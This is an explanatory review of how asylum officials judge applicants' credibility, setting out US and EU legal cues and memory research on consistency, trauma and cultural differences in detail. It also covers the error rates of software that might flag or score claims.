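# Automated credibility judgments in asylum cases and the evidence on demeanour, consistency and detail

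## How asylum decisions depend on whether the applicant is believed

Credibility assessment is the part of an asylum procedure in which an official decides which of the applicant's statements to accept as fact. *Credibility as a fuzzy concept in refugee law* (Jarlner, Hertz and colleagues, 2026), a review of the academic literature, reports that this assessment settles the outcome of most asylum cases. Officials often have little besides the applicant's own account, so they look for credibility cues, which are signs of truth or lying. These include the applicant's demeanour (how someone looks and sounds while testifying, including gaze, emotion, hesitation and posture), the consistency of the story from one telling to the next, and the amount of detail. Over the past decade, governments have also begun to use or test software in asylum and border procedures, and some of it bears on whom to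 believe.

### Who counts as a refugee, and on what evidence

The 1951 Refugee Convention, read with its 1967 Protocol, defines a refugee as a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there and is unable or, because of that fear, unwilling to seek that country's protection. The persecution must be on one of five grounds: race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The U.S. Code's section *Asylum* adds that the ground must be "at least one central reason" for the persecution. The European Union also protects people who face a real risk of serious harm, such as torture, for reasons other than these five grounds.

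National courts and UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, interpret "well-founded fear" as requiring both that the applicant is afraid and that the circumstances justify the fear. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination?*, Kinchin and Mougouei (2022) argue for dropping the first requirement because it obliges officials to judge a state of mind as well as a danger. Officials have much more reason to study an applicant's face and voice when they must decide whether the person is frightened than when they only have to estimate the danger.

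Few applicants arrive with papers that prove what happened to them, so documents seldom settle an asylum claim. Herlihy and Turner (2015) point out in *Untested assumptions* that states that torture people generally do not publish the fact. Applicants often testify through an interpreter. Mackey, a refugee law judge, describes interpreters and cross-cultural difficulties as the norm in this work in the presentation *Assessment of Credibility under the EU Qualifications Directive*.

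In the United States, asylum applicants bear the burden of proof. They can meet it with testimony alone, but only if the decision-maker finds the testimony credible, persuasive and specific enough. Even then, the decision-maker may ask for corroboration, which the applicant must provide unless they do not have it and cannot reasonably get it. European guidance divides the work more evenly between applicant and case officer. Under the EUAA's *Practical Guide on Evidence and Risk Assessment* (2024), a non-binding text from the EU's asylum agency, applicants must make a genuine effort to provide what they have and explain what is missing. The case officer must obtain information about the country of origin, ask about anything unclear and raise apparent credibility problems with the applicant.

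### From interview to appeal

Most asylum procedures move from registration to a personal interview, a written decision and then an appeal. Barring exceptional circumstances, US law requires the first interview or hearing within 45 days of filing and a first decision within 180. The losing side then has 30 days to appeal. Cases often take longer in practice, and Kinchin and Mougouei reported in 2022 that delays were growing in most countries' systems. In Denmark, every refusal by the Immigration Service goes automatically to the Refugee Appeals Board, whose ruling is final.

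The EUAA guide divides the decision into three separate steps. The case officer first gathers evidence and formulates the "material facts", those that bear on whether the person qualifies. The officer then assesses credibility, accepting or rejecting each material fact. Finally, the officer assesses risk by deciding whether the accepted facts show a danger of persecution or serious harm on return.

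Suppose an eighteen-year-old farmer says that an armed group pressed him to join and that he fled before it could force him. The case officer may believe him completely and still refuse the claim, because reports on the country show that the army has since driven the group out of his district and that its recruiters have not come back.

Some applicants are refused asylum even though they are believed. For *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions* (2026), Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues had refugee-law experts label 273 published decisions of the Danish appeals board by whether the board had assessed credibility and with what result. Of the 199 decisions that upheld a refusal, 132 contained a negative credibility assessment and 40 contained none. In the other 27, the board believed the applicant on balance but still upheld the refusal. The researchers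 stratified their sample by period, so 27 in 199 is not an estimate of the national rate. These cases do show that anyone who trains or tests software on asylum outcomes cannot treat a refusal as a finding of dishonesty.

Refugee law sets a low standard of proof for future risk. The standard in the EUAA guide is a "reasonable degree of likelihood" of persecution or serious harm, and the US Supreme Court suggested in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that a one-in-ten chance of persecution can be enough. But the officer decides which facts to accept before estimating that chance. If the officer has already rejected the applicant's arrest and torture as invented, the low standard is little help, because few facts remain to support a finding of risk.

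### The cues that law and guidance name

The current American list dates from the REAL ID Act of 2005, which governs applications made on or after 11 May of that year. The list differs from the European guidance most sharply on demeanour.

| Cue | U.S. Code | EUAA guide |
|---|---|---|
| Demeanour | Named, with candour and responsiveness | Not among the credibility indicators |
| Consistency | Between written and oral statements, within each statement, and with other evidence | Within the applicant's account, with country information, and with documents and other evidence |
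| Detail | Testimony must refer to "specific facts" | Sufficient detail and specificity |
| Plausibility | "Inherent plausibility" of the account | Named |
| Promptness | One-year filing deadline, separate from the credibility clause | Not an indicator, but relevant to the benefit of the doubt |

Unlike the other cues, promptness can determine whether a person may apply at all. In the United States, an adult who files more than a year after arrival loses the right to apply unless changed or extraordinary circumstances excuse the delay. The EU's 2011 Qualification Directive, on which the guide is based, requires officials to accept unsupported statements if several conditions are all met, including that the person applied as early as possible or had good reason not to. Promptness also matters informally. Herlihy and Turner describe their earlier study of written judgments by British immigration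 judges. Some of the judges assumed that a truthful person discloses everything important early, even a rape, and even to an official at a first interview.

The American statute gives decision-makers the broadest discretion on consistency. They may rely on any inconsistency, inaccuracy or falsehood "without regard to whether" it "goes to the heart of the applicant's claim". The applicant may have made the statements at any time, under oath or not. Before the Act, as the appeals court explained in *M. H.B. v. Atty Gen USA*, minor omissions or inconsistencies away from the heart of the claim could not support an adverse finding. Peripheral details, such as a date or the colour of a car, could therefore raise doubt but could not defeat a claim by themselves.

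The statute contains some restraints. It uses "may" rather than "must", and it requires the decision-maker to consider the totality of the circumstances, including those in which the applicant made each statement. It creates no initial presumption that the applicant is credible, but one arises on appeal if the first decision-maker made no explicit adverse finding. The individual judge largely determines how much these restraints protect a truthful applicant who gets a date wrong.

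*Beyond Proof* (2013), UNHCR's report on credibility assessment in EU asylum systems, takes a different approach. Its indicators are detail, internal consistency, consistency with what relatives and witnesses say, consistency with country information, and plausibility, but not demeanour. According to Herlihy and Turner, the report drew on a review of memory research. Under the EUAA guide, which follows the same approach, officers should allow for anything that may distort their reading of the cues: the applicant's memory, trauma, age, education and culture, the officer's workload, stress and bias, and the conditions of the interview. They are also supposed to weigh all the findings on a material fact together, both favourable and unfavourable. An isolated slip is therefore less likely to decide a European case, at least where officers follow the guide.

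Leaving demeanour off a list does not stop an interviewer from noticing it. The European texts still include detail, consistency and plausibility, and judging each of these depends on assumptions about how truthful people talk and act. *Psychological research evidence in refugee status determination* (2023) identifies assumptions about what kinds of details people remember, how stable their memories are, how they respond to danger and what they understand of the asylum system. The British judges whom Herlihy and Turner describe made similar assumptions about fear. One found it hard to believe that a husband would send his wife abroad ahead of his own sister, who had been raped.

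### A concept without an agreed meaning

The differing lists reflect a disagreement about what credibility is, which no binding international rule settles. Jarlner and colleagues reviewed 117 journal articles from many disciplines and treated credibility as a "fuzzy concept", one with vague boundaries and a meaning that shifts with context. The deepest division they found was between authors who treat credibility as a feature of the testimony and those who treat it as something closer to a trait of the person.

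If credibility is a property of the testimony, an official can believe that soldiers arrested a man but doubt his account of how he escaped, whereas if it is a property of the person, one proven falsehood, perhaps about his route to Europe, can discredit everything else he says. The EUAA's method of accepting or rejecting each material fact separately fits the first view. The American clause that lets officials consider falsehoods that are not central to the claim makes more sense under the second.

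Jarlner and colleagues conclude that continued reliance on certain indicators is scientifically and legally flawed, and they doubt that national systems can produce fair and coherent outcomes. *An empirical analysis of credibility assessment in German asylum cases* (2023), however, found the procedure in German courts "far from flawless" but capable of producing convincing decisions, and recommended refinement and safeguards. The conclusions may differ partly because the studies looked at different things, since a convincing, well-reasoned decision can still be wrong about what happened.

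A shared written definition can reduce this kind of vagueness for some purposes. In the Danish study, two experts used 73 cases to work out a definition of a credibility assessment, then separately labelled 200 further decisions and agreed on 196. But their task was to recognise what the board had concluded. It is harder to judge whether the board was correct, and the experts could not have done so from the files.

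### Two kinds of error

Measuring how often officials get credibility wrong requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether an account is true. Asylum files rarely contain it. Refused applicants leave or disappear from view, and accepted ones have no reason to reopen the matter. *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) calls this lack of ground truth the fundamental challenge for AI in the field. It points to arbitrary differences between individual decision-makers, which make past decisions a poor substitute for the truth.

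Two further quantities matter, but both are hard to measure without ground truth. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are fabricated. The false positive rate is the share of truthful accounts that a test or tool flags as suspect. People easily confuse this with the share of flagged accounts that are truthful, which can be far higher.

Take an invented tool that flags 70 per cent of fabricated accounts and 20 per cent of truthful ones, and run it on 1,000 claims:

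| Base rate of fabrication | Fabricated accounts flagged | Truthful accounts flagged | Truthful share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 190 | 84% |
| 20% | 140 | 160 | 53% |
| 50% | 350 | 100 | 22% |

The tool is the same in every row. In general, the share of flagged accounts that are truthful is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*], where *b* is the base rate of fabrication, *s* is the share of fabricated accounts that the tool catches and *f* is the false positive rate. When fabrication is uncommon, most of the people the tool flags are telling the truth, even if the tool is fairly good.

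Nobody knows what share of asylum claims are false. Refusal rates overstate it to the extent that officials refuse people they believe or disbelieve people who are truthful, and understate it to the extent that good liars succeed. An article on Verfassungsblog argues that the "culture of disbelief" in many asylum systems looks unfounded, since statistics frequently show that most applicants are entitled to protection. Those grant rates are suggestive, but like refusal rates, they record what officials decided, not whether applicants were truthful.

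The two possible errors also differ in the harm they can do. Wrongful disbelief, in which a truthful applicant is judged not credible, can send a person back to torture or death. A research programme at Toronto Metropolitan University calls the rejection of truthful testimony "a potentially fatal mistake" in its *Governing Framework*. The opposite error protects someone who does not need it. That harms the state and public trust in the system, but a state can often undo it later. Under US law, for example, asylum carries no right to remain permanently. A wrongful refusal is harder to correct, even if the applicant is still in the country, because an earlier denial bars a new US application unless circumstances have changed.

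If wrongful disbelief is *k* times as bad as wrongful belief, an official who wants to minimise expected harm should disbelieve an account only when the probability of fabrication exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). With *k* at 10, that threshold is about 91 per cent. The share of accounts flagged by the invented tool that are fabricated is below this in every row of the table, including the last, where it is 78 per cent. Choosing *k* is a moral and political decision, and asylum laws do not state a number. But giving the two errors equal weight, whether in an official's judgment or a tool's design, means setting *k* to 1.

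### What software can do with a claim

Software can search, summarise, flag, score or decide as part of this process. A search tool finds material such as reports on a country or rulings in similar cases. A summarising tool shortens documents such as interview transcripts. A flagging tool marks something for an official's attention, such as a passage that also appears in another person's application. A scoring tool gives the claim or the claimant a number or category, such as a probability of deception. A deciding system grants or refuses asylum without human judgment.

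The systems known to be in use in asylum procedures mostly search, summarise or flag. Britain has trialled a tool that summarises interview transcripts and another, the Asylum Policy Search tool, that retrieves and summarises country information. Scoring is easier to find in other areas of immigration. Kinchin and Mougouei cite a 2019 press report that the British Home Office sorted visa applications into red, yellow and green by risk. They also cite a 2018 tender in which Canada explored whether machine learning could help immigration and refugee officials assess the merits of an application before the final decision.

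A tool can affect whom an official believes without scoring anyone. If a summary omits the applicant's explanation for a changed date, the official sees only the contradiction. An outdated country report at the top of the search results can make a true story look implausible. Flags often do depend on a score, which the software computes but the official doesn't see. The flag appears only when the score passes a set limit, and whoever sets that limit also sets the false positive rate, even if nobody has measured it.

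The Verfassungsblog essay opposes handing the assessment of "real risk" to current AI, on the grounds that such systems handle low-probability predictions about individuals poorly and that language models tend to invent answers when they should indicate uncertainty. The essay bases this argument on how the technology works and reports no test on asylum claims. It suggests checking the institution's own work with software instead. Software could search transcripts for translation errors, which many suspect of causing refusals, or alert an official whose run of consecutive rejections differs sharply from the average.

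## Whether truthful refugees tell the same story twice

Officials who treat contradictions as a sign of lying assume that a truthful person tells roughly the same story each time. Asylum files can't be used to test this assumption because they don't show which applicants told the truth. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) avoided this problem in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, a paper in the medical journal *BMJ*, by interviewing refugees who already had permission to stay and so had no claim to defend.

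### Two interviews with nothing at stake

The participants were Kosovan Albanians and Bosnians whom Britain had admitted under UNHCR group programmes. None had needed to describe persecution to get their status, and the interviews were not part of any treatment or legal case, so they had no obvious reason to invent anything. This also makes such refugees a possible test set for software. However, the researchers could not check the stories against what had happened.

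Herlihy interviewed 43 people with an interpreter, and interviewed 39 of them again 3 to 32 weeks later. Each participant chose one traumatic and one non-traumatic event, then answered 15 set questions about the traumatic event, including its date, and similar questions about the other. After each answer, the participant rated that detail as central or peripheral to the experience. Herlihy asked the same questions at the second interview.

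The researchers then calculated a discrepancy rate by dividing the number of details that differed at the second interview, including new ones, by the number of details in the first. If a man gave 40 details the first time, then changed eight and added five, his rate would be 13/40, or about 0.33.

Every participant's account changed. The average discrepancy rate was 0.32, and individual rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.65. These rates count added details as discrepancies, so the average does not mean that people contradicted a third of what they had said. Some changes were matters of degree, as when one man first said "we were slapped around" and later said "we were badly beaten".

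Peripheral details changed more often than central ones, but the evidence for this is not strong. The difference was statistically significant in the whole sample, but among the 27 Kosovans alone it was borderline on one test (p = 0.05) and not significant on another (p = 0.18). The participants also decided for themselves which details were peripheral, whereas an official is more likely to go by what matters legally. The date of an arrest, for example, can be central to a claim but mean little to the person arrested.

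The finding with the most serious implications for asylum concerns delay. The researchers split the participants by their scores on a questionnaire for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which can follow trauma and involves changes in memory and emotion as well as avoidance. Among the high scorers, discrepancies were strongly correlated with the time between interviews (0.70). Among the low scorers there was no such link (−0.12). If this holds generally, a state that takes longer to decide makes its most traumatised applicants look less truthful. But Herlihy and colleagues had not predicted the effect and warned that it might be a chance finding. The effect of delay is also hard to separate from that of nationality, since the Bosnians waited 159 days on average and the Kosovans 29.

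The 2002 study needs a large replication. *Just Tell Us What Happened To You* (Herlihy, Jobson and Turner, 2012), a review of memory research relevant to asylum, cites one attempt with only seven participants, which did not find the same pattern. Preliminary data from repeated interviews with 69 trauma survivors in Britain, reported in Herlihy's conference abstract *Psychological evidence and asylum decision making* (2013), again showed significant inconsistency. Vukčević Marković, Kovačević and Bjekić still relied on the 2002 paper when they warned, in *Refugee Status Determination Procedure and Mental Health of the Applicant* (2021), that delay increases discrepancies in severely traumatised applicants. Most memory research on refugees uses other methods. Narrative interviews are the most common, according to *A Systematic Review of Autobiographical Memory and Mental Health Research on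 Refugees*, and a single interview cannot show how a story changes.

Larger studies have given people a checklist of events and repeated it years later. In *Longitudinal study of posttraumatic stress disorder, depression, and changes in traumatic memories*, Mollica, Caridad and Massagli (2007) asked 376 Bosnian refugees about 54 kinds of wartime trauma in 1996 and again in 1999. All but four changed at least some of their answers. The International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS) describes a study in which 52 of 59 Gulf War veterans changed at least one answer over two years. The item they changed most often was whether they had faced extreme threat to their personal safety, which is not a peripheral detail.

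However, Peace and Porter, whose work the 2012 review also covers, followed 49 community volunteers for up to five years and found that their traumatic memories were *more* consistent than their happy ones. They suggested that such volunteers may have had more chance than others to talk through their experiences and form a coherent account. That would fit with the refugee results, since many refugees have told nobody what happened to them. This explanation is still a conjecture, but the finding is a reason not to assume that trauma always makes accounts inconsistent.

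### Why a true account changes

As Herlihy and colleagues explain in their 2012 review, a person who recalls an event combines what they remember of it with general knowledge of how such events usually go. General knowledge makes up more of the recollection as time passes. This is a particular problem when the same thing happened many times. A man whom the police detained five times may blend those detentions one way at his first interview and another way at his second, and the interviewer may never have asked whether he was detained more than once. Participants in the 2002 study commonly reported this difficulty.

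Dates are especially unreliable. Burt, Kemp and Conway asked people to date events from diaries they had kept in 1987 and 1988, more than ten years earlier. Errors increased with the age of the event, and participants accepted 22 per cent of the invented events that the researchers had mixed in. Yet British officials once held a one-day difference against an applicant who described hearing by telephone on 30 October 1995 that a court had sentenced the Nigerian writer Ken Saro-Wiwa. The court had passed sentence on the 31st.

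People also remember more as they keep thinking about an event or discuss it with others who were there, which psychologists call reminiscence. Mood affects memory too. Depressed people recall negative memories more readily, and the man who first spoke of slaps may have felt worse at the second interview.

Trauma can also make truthful accounts inconsistent. People with PTSD tend to avoid conversations that bring the event back, and some cannot remember an important part of it. Clinicians use both symptoms to diagnose PTSD. Many people with the condition dissociate when questioned, becoming cut off from their surroundings. Depression and PTSD are also associated with overgeneral memory, a tendency to recall categories of events when asked for a specific one. Therapists who treat PTSD often help patients turn fragments into an ordered story, so an applicant treated between the interview and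 the appeal may return with a clearer and different version. Studies of whether narratives become more orderly in therapy have had mixed results.

In *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* (2021), Saadi, Hampton and colleagues examined 193 affidavits that clinicians had written between 1987 and 2017 for people seeking asylum or similar protection. The clinicians had noted memory loss in 40 of them (21 per cent). The odds of memory loss were about three times as high for people diagnosed with PTSD or depression as for people without such a diagnosis, but head injury was not significantly associated with memory loss.

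Some of these applicants had gaps in their memory of the event, and others could not put events in order. A 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo described her ordeals to the clinician as though they had happened over a few months, but her affidavit spread them over several years. An official who compared the two documents would find a contradiction. The 21 per cent figure does not apply to asylum seekers in general, because the sample came from people whom a medical charity's network had evaluated, and Saadi and colleagues could count only the memory problems that a clinician had happened to record.

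Small changes in the wording of a question also alter the details people give, and people answer more consistently about broad categories of events than about narrowly defined ones. One British refusal letter cited as an inconsistency that an applicant had written of hiding at a friend's house for four days but said three in the interview. Someone who stays from Monday to Thursday may truthfully answer four, counting days, or three, counting nights, depending on how the official asks.

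### What people leave out at first

Late disclosure is a form of inconsistency in which a person mentions something important only in a later account. In *Impact of sexual violence on disclosure during Home Office interviews* (2007), Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin asked 27 refugees and asylum seekers in London about their main interview with the Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims in Britain. Fifteen were survivors of rape or sexual torture, according to clinicians, caseworkers or medical notes. The other 12 had suffered or witnessed other kinds of violence.

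On a scale from 1 to 4, survivors of sexual violence rated the difficulty of disclosing personal information at 3.5 on average, and the other participants rated it at 1.7. The survivors also scored higher on shame, on dissociation around the time of the interview and on the avoidance symptoms of PTSD. The gap in difficulty ratings remained when the researchers adjusted for each of these factors separately. Eight participants, all survivors of sexual violence, said they had kept some things back because their culture considers it wrong to talk about them.

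Twenty of the 27 first talked about the trauma after they reached Britain, and 13 of those spoke first to a Home Office official. One said, "I only told the interviewer about 10%".

Interviewers caused some of the omissions. Ten participants wanted to describe what had happened but said they got no chance, because the official seemed more interested in facts about their country and their route to Britain. Five of the survivors recalled disclosing sexual violence, and all five said the official then stopped them from saying more. Another participant gave short answers because the interviewer asked for them, and later had to explain in court why the details were missing.

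The participants were recalling interviews held three to four years earlier on average, and more than half of them came from a trauma clinic. Bögner and colleagues found no link between difficulty in disclosing and the decision on the claim, but 27 cases were unlikely to reveal one. *The texture of narrative dilemmas* supports the general pattern. The British professionals interviewed for it, who work with asylum seekers, described clients who revealed traumatic events bit by bit as trust grew, or only after they had received permission to stay, by which time the information was too late to help the claim.

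People can also withdraw what they have disclosed. In the Bosnian study, 115 participants said in 1996 that they had witnessed rape, but none of them said so in 1999. Mollica and colleagues considered whether these participants wanted to leave the past behind or found rape difficult to report. An official with both sets of answers might conclude that all 115 had lied in 1996, though shame or fear could equally have kept them from repeating the disclosure in 1999.

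### Errors in interpreting and dating

An applicant who gives the same answer twice can appear inconsistent if two interpreters translate it differently. Some languages, for example, use one word for a brother and a male cousin. If an applicant uses that word for a relative who died, one interpreter may choose "brother" and another "cousin", and the English transcripts will differ. Herlihy also worked through interpreters in the 2002 study, and the discrepancy rate of 0.32 did not separate differences in translation from changes in the participants' memories, so some of it may be due to the interpreters.

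The language of an interview can affect the memory itself. In an experiment described in the 2012 review, Marian and Kaushanskaya asked Russian-English bilinguals to recall events from their lives. The participants' stories centred more on the individual when told in English and more on the group when told in Russian, whichever language they had been using when the event happened. An applicant who relies on an interpreter at first but speaks the host country's language by the appeal could shift emphasis in the same way.

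Differences between calendars cause errors that are easier to trace. The Ethiopian year begins on 11 or 12 September, and its number is seven or eight lower than that of the Western year. The Ethiopian month of Tahsas 1994 ran from 10 December 2001 to 8 January 2002. Suppose a woman says at two interviews that soldiers came in Tahsas 1994. If one interpreter adds seven to the year and the other adds eight, her two accounts will appear to differ by a year. Many Ethiopians also count the hours from dawn, so "two o'clock" in the morning means 8 a.m. In Iran the year starts at the spring equinox, so January 2023 falls in the same Iranian year, 1401, as the summer of 2022.

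Other applicants date events by a harvest, a religious feast or a death in the family. If an official insists on a month, the applicant or the interpreter has to guess, and the guess may be different at the next interview. If the transcript keeps the applicant's own words beside the converted date, someone can find the mistake later. Without those words, neither an official nor a program comparing two English texts can tell whether the applicant remembered the event differently or the date was converted differently.

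### Whether liars are any less consistent

Herlihy and Turner report that Granhag, Strömwall and Hartwig studied Swedish Migration Board staff in 2005 and found that their most common rule of thumb was to look for contradictions between tellings of a story. The staff knew no more about research on signs of lying than a comparison group of students, and they said they needed training. According to the psychology magazine Psykologtidningen, Granhag later worked on a decision aid for Swedish migration officials that included material on memory, trauma and the passage of time.

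The 2002 study had no liars in it, so it measured only how often truthful people are inconsistent. If liars are inconsistent far more often, contradictions are still evidence of lying. Herlihy and Turner acknowledge this gap, and in 2015 they wrote that the next big challenge was to find out whether discrepancies follow different patterns in truthful and deceptive accounts, for example whether an outright contradiction is stronger evidence of lying than an added detail.

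The objection is sound, but the study does refute the simplest version of the rule, that any discrepancy is suspicious. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence by its likelihood ratio, here the share of liars with a discrepancy divided by the share of truthful people with one. A discrepancy makes lying more probable only if this ratio is above 1. All 39 truthful participants had at least one discrepancy, so the ratio is at most 1, even if every liar has one too. The sample is small, and the true share among such refugees could be as low as about 93 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), but that would raise the ratio to no more than about 1.08. When interviewers ask as many questions as Herlihy did and count additions as discrepancies, a single discrepancy is almost no evidence of lying. A large number of discrepancies, or a particular kind, might still be evidence.

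To test whether consistency indicates truthfulness, researchers have to compare liars with truthful people. In laboratory studies, they ask some participants to lie about something they have done or seen and others to tell the truth. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, a set of four meta-analyses, combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. The effect size, *g*, is the difference between the average consistency of truth-tellers and liars, measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, *g* can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen liar is less consistent than a randomly chosen truth-teller, which is 50 per cent when the groups do not differ.

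| Comparison | Example in an asylum case | *g* | Chance that the liar is less consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | Two answers in the same interview | 0.22 | 56% |
| Between statements by one person | Interview and appeal hearing | 0.05 | 51% |
| Between members of a group | Husband and wife | 0.39 (not significant) | 61% |
| Between statement and evidence | Account and passport stamp | 1.38 | 84% |

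Comparing accounts given at interview and appeal, a common basis for refusals, was almost useless for telling liars from truth-tellers. The data were nearly ten times as likely if the two groups do not differ on this measure as if they do. There was a small difference within single statements, but it came mainly from rare contradictions and was fragile, according to the analysis.

One explanation is that a liar who expects a second interview memorises the story and repeats it, while a truthful person rebuilds the memory each time and lets small changes in. In an experiment by Granhag and Strömwall, participants watched a staged violent incident and gave three statements over 11 days, half of them lying to protect the culprits. Nobody in either group directly contradicted themselves. The liars added new details more often, which gives some support to suspicion of added details, but no participant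 had an experience such as rape to disclose. The thesis *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* adds that familiarity with an event helps both liars and truth-tellers stay consistent, an advantage that someone who borrows a brother's true story would have.

Asylum cases differ from these experiments in ways that could make liars either more or less likely than truthful applicants to contradict themselves. A person with an invented claim has months to rehearse it and a strong reason to do so, but also has to keep it up for years and under much longer questioning. Truthful applicants may be less consistent than truthful laboratory volunteers, because they are often more traumatised and wait longer between tellings.

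Conflict with outside evidence is a much better sign of lying, at least in the laboratory, and it was most useful when interviewers withheld the evidence until late or revealed it gradually. But the researchers in these experiments know that their evidence is correct. A passport stamp is almost as certain, but a general report on conditions in a country may be out of date or may not cover what happened in one village.

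### What a consistency score would measure

Suppose a program scores the consistency between the transcripts of an applicant's two interviews and flags the lowest scores. If the laboratory figure of 0.05 carried over to asylum, a threshold that flagged 20 per cent of truthful claims would flag only about 21 per cent of fabricated ones. If one claim in five were fabricated, the program would flag 160 truthful claims and about 43 fabricated ones in every 1,000. About 79 per cent of the flagged claims would be truthful, compared with 80 per cent of all claims. An official would probably not realise that the flag gave almost no information about whether a claim was truthful.

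A program that reads more closely than a human does could make matters worse. If a truthful person has a 5 per cent chance of changing any given detail, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one change is 79 per cent over 30 details and more than 99 per cent over 100. A raw count of contradictions therefore penalises applicants who talk at length or whom officials question repeatedly. Dividing the count by the number of details, as in the 2002 study, removes that bias but does not correct for delay or PTSD. If the study's finding on delay is right, the score would partly measure how long the state kept a traumatised person waiting.

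Designers could at least have the program treat added details differently from contradictions. A rape first mentioned at appeal should not lower a score in the same way as two incompatible dates. The program would also need a record of what the official asked each time, how much time passed between accounts, and which calendar and original words lie behind the English. It is still unclear whether even such a score would separate true claims from false ones, because the laboratory studies have not properly distinguished central from peripheral inconsistencies and the refugee studies have included no liars.

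A list of discrepancies implies less about credibility than a score does. An official can put each item to the applicant, who may explain, for example, that two dates are the same day in different calendars. The list does harm if the official treats its length as a verdict, or first sees it when writing the refusal.

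## Whether truthful accounts are detailed, across cultures and after trauma

American law and European guidance both treat detail as a sign of credibility, on the assumption that people who lived through an event can describe it in detail and that people who made it up usually cannot. An applicant who gives too few details can therefore seem to have invented the whole story, though adding new ones later can make the applicant look inconsistent.

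In *What Assumptions about Human Behaviour Underlie Asylum Judgments?*, Herlihy, Gleeson and Turner (2010) found that British immigration judges also assumed in their written reasons that true accounts are detailed. The researchers obtained 30 appeal decisions, dated 2001 to 2007, from the files of two law firms. They used 20 to work out what counts as an assumption and drew 117 examples from the other ten. In their view, the assumption about detail agrees with memory research, but the judges' belief that true accounts stay consistent does not. Some judges also expected too much detail from memory. One wrote, "I would have expected a raped person to know when they were raped".

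An applicant can also seem to say too much. One judge believed a man partly because he answered in a measured way and did not seem to embellish. Herlihy and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers should give neither more nor less information than the occasion requires, but applicants have to guess how much that is.

The British sample was too small to show how common the assumption is. *Investigating deception findings in Canadian refugee status rejections* (Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie, 2025) examined 89 refusals from 2019 in which an adjudicator had found that the claimant lied. In 42 of them (47 per cent), the reasoning relied on an assumption about detail. Adjudicators explicitly cited a lack of detail in only 14 refusals and vagueness or evasiveness in 17, while they cited an inconsistency in 78. Refugee lawyers also rated how much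 each kind of reason contributed. They thought the general quality of the testimony, a category that includes lack of detail, could have sustained the finding alone in two of the 25 decisions that relied on it. In these cases, a lack of detail mostly added to doubts that the adjudicator also had for other reasons.

### General memories after trauma

PTSD and depression are associated with overgeneral memory, which is a problem for asylum applicants who have to give details. Most of the evidence for this association came from Western participants, so Graham, Herlihy and Brewin (2014) tested 38 asylum seekers and refugees from 18 countries in Africa, South America, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They recruited the participants through clinics and community groups.

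The researchers first diagnosed PTSD and depression in clinical interviews. They then gave a memory test in which the participant hears or reads a single word and tries to recall a specific event, one that happened on a particular day. If the word is "afraid", an overgeneral answer would be "I was afraid whenever the police came to the market", and a specific one would be "I was afraid the morning two policemen overturned my stall and took my brother". Both may be true, but the first sounds more like something anyone could say about a country with a brutal police force.

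Participants with PTSD and depression recalled a lower proportion of specific memories than other participants, after the researchers adjusted for words that prompted no memory. Those with PTSD also more often failed to recall any memory. CSEL's *Digested* (2014), a summary from the London research centre that Herlihy and Turner founded, concludes that people with PTSD may be less likely to be believed because officials expect credible accounts to be detailed.

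The study could not separate the effects of PTSD from those of depression. Overgeneral memory is particularly associated with depression, which Herlihy and Turner describe as often poorly addressed in the asylum system. An official who makes allowances only for PTSD could therefore treat a depressed applicant's vagueness as evasion.

Symptom severity may not be a good guide either. In the master's thesis *Individual differences in posttraumatic stress symptoms*, Haaze (2022) gave the same kind of test to 56 severely traumatised refugees and found no link between the severity of their PTSD and how often they answered in general terms. This is compatible with the 2014 result, since a comparison among severely traumatised people cannot show how they differ from people without PTSD. But it does not support the idea that an official could use an applicant's symptom score to work out how much vagueness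 to excuse.

An asylum interview also prompts memory much better than a one-word cue, because the official asks about a particular arrest and can follow up. Good questions might therefore recover details that the test does not. But people with PTSD also tend to recall ordinary events in general terms, so an applicant may be as vague about school or the journey to Europe as about prison. If an official compares these accounts and finds them equally vague, trauma may still be the reason.

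### Upbringing and the kind of detail people give

Psychologists distinguish individualist cultures, which emphasise a person's autonomy, from collectivist ones, which emphasise ties to family and group. *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* (Taylor, Larner and colleagues, 2017) links the two to different ways of remembering. People from individualist backgrounds tend to recount what they personally saw, felt and understood, while people from collectivist backgrounds put more emphasis on relationships and on what the group did. Paspalanova found that, in memories of a controversial public event, the more individualist participants gave more sensory details and the more collectivist ones said more about relationships.

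An official who asks what a cell looked like wants sensory detail. If the applicant replies by naming the cousins who shared it and saying which of them later fled, he has given plenty of detail, but perhaps not the kind the official writes down.

The way people remember also depends on the situation. Wang prompted Asian Americans to think of themselves either as Americans or as Asians, and the prompt affected whether they reported more about their own feelings and judgments or about relationships and group activities. Taylor and colleagues infer that a South Asian immigrant would report more self-focused memories to a white British police interviewer than they otherwise would.

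The average differences in cultural values are modest. Taylor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Oyserman and colleagues in which Africans and European Americans differed by 0.39 standard deviations on individualism. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen European American would be more individualist than a randomly chosen African only about 61 per cent of the time. Nationality is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a particular applicant remembers.

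Differences in how much people say can be much larger. For *Cross-cultural verbal deception* (2018), Leal, Vrij and colleagues interviewed 153 pairs of friends, who were British and Chinese students in Britain, and Arab citizens of Israel recruited at an Israeli university. Truthful British pairs gave an average of 142 details about a visit to a restaurant, 61 per cent more than truthful Arab pairs and 82 per cent more than truthful Chinese pairs.

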